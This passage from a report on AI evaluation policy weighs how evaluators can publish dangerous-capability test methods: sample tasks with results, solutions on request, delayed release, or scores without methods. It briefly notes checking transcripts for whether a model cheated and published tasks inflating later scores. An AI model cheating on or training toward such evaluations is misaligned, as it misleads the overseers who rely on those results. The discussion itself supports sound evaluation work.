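so an outsider could easily measure anything from 20% to 80%. The sample is much more useful if the institute also publishes the model's result on every released task. She can then compare the ten results one by one, and a large disagreement would suggest that her scaffold or scoring differs from the institute's. But if the institute picked unusually clear or easy tasks to release, she would get a misleading impression of the rest.

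As a similar compromise, CAISI suggests providing solutions only on request. This makes it harder for automated programs to collect them as training data, but serious researchers can still use them to look for cheating.

#### Delayed publication

An evaluator can publish a method after a fixed period or once a task set is saturated. By the earlier estimates, a popular method would probably have lost its advantage after six months, so publishing it then would give away little. Publishing the specialist method at that point would more often than not reveal something outsiders still lacked.

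A model's release can also end the need for secrecy, as it did for the parts of METR's work that depended only on access to the model. But if evaluators delay publication, errors in a result may not be corrected before people act on it. A developer usually decides whether to release a model within weeks of testing it, so a flaw in the test found six months later can't change that decision. Even after a delay, published tasks can still help new models score higher on similar tests.

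#### Results without the method

The most restrictive option is to publish a score or judgement and withhold everything else. This warns the public without revealing the method, but other evaluators can't improve on it or find errors in it.

Withholding the method matters more when a model fails than when it succeeds. One genuine success at a dangerous task proves that the model has the ability, however the evaluator obtained it, and a trusted reviewer could confirm from the transcript that the model didn't cheat. The conclusion from a failure depends on how hard the evaluator tried, so readers need to know the scaffold, the budget, and whether she attempted fine-tuning.

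Publishing a method that worked is riskier than publishing one that failed, because it is more useful to a criminal. Evaluators could therefore be much more open about the methods behind reassuring results than about those behind alarming ones. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published some failed methods but not the details of the training runs, which outsiders would need to judge whether the training was good enough to support a reassuring conclusion.
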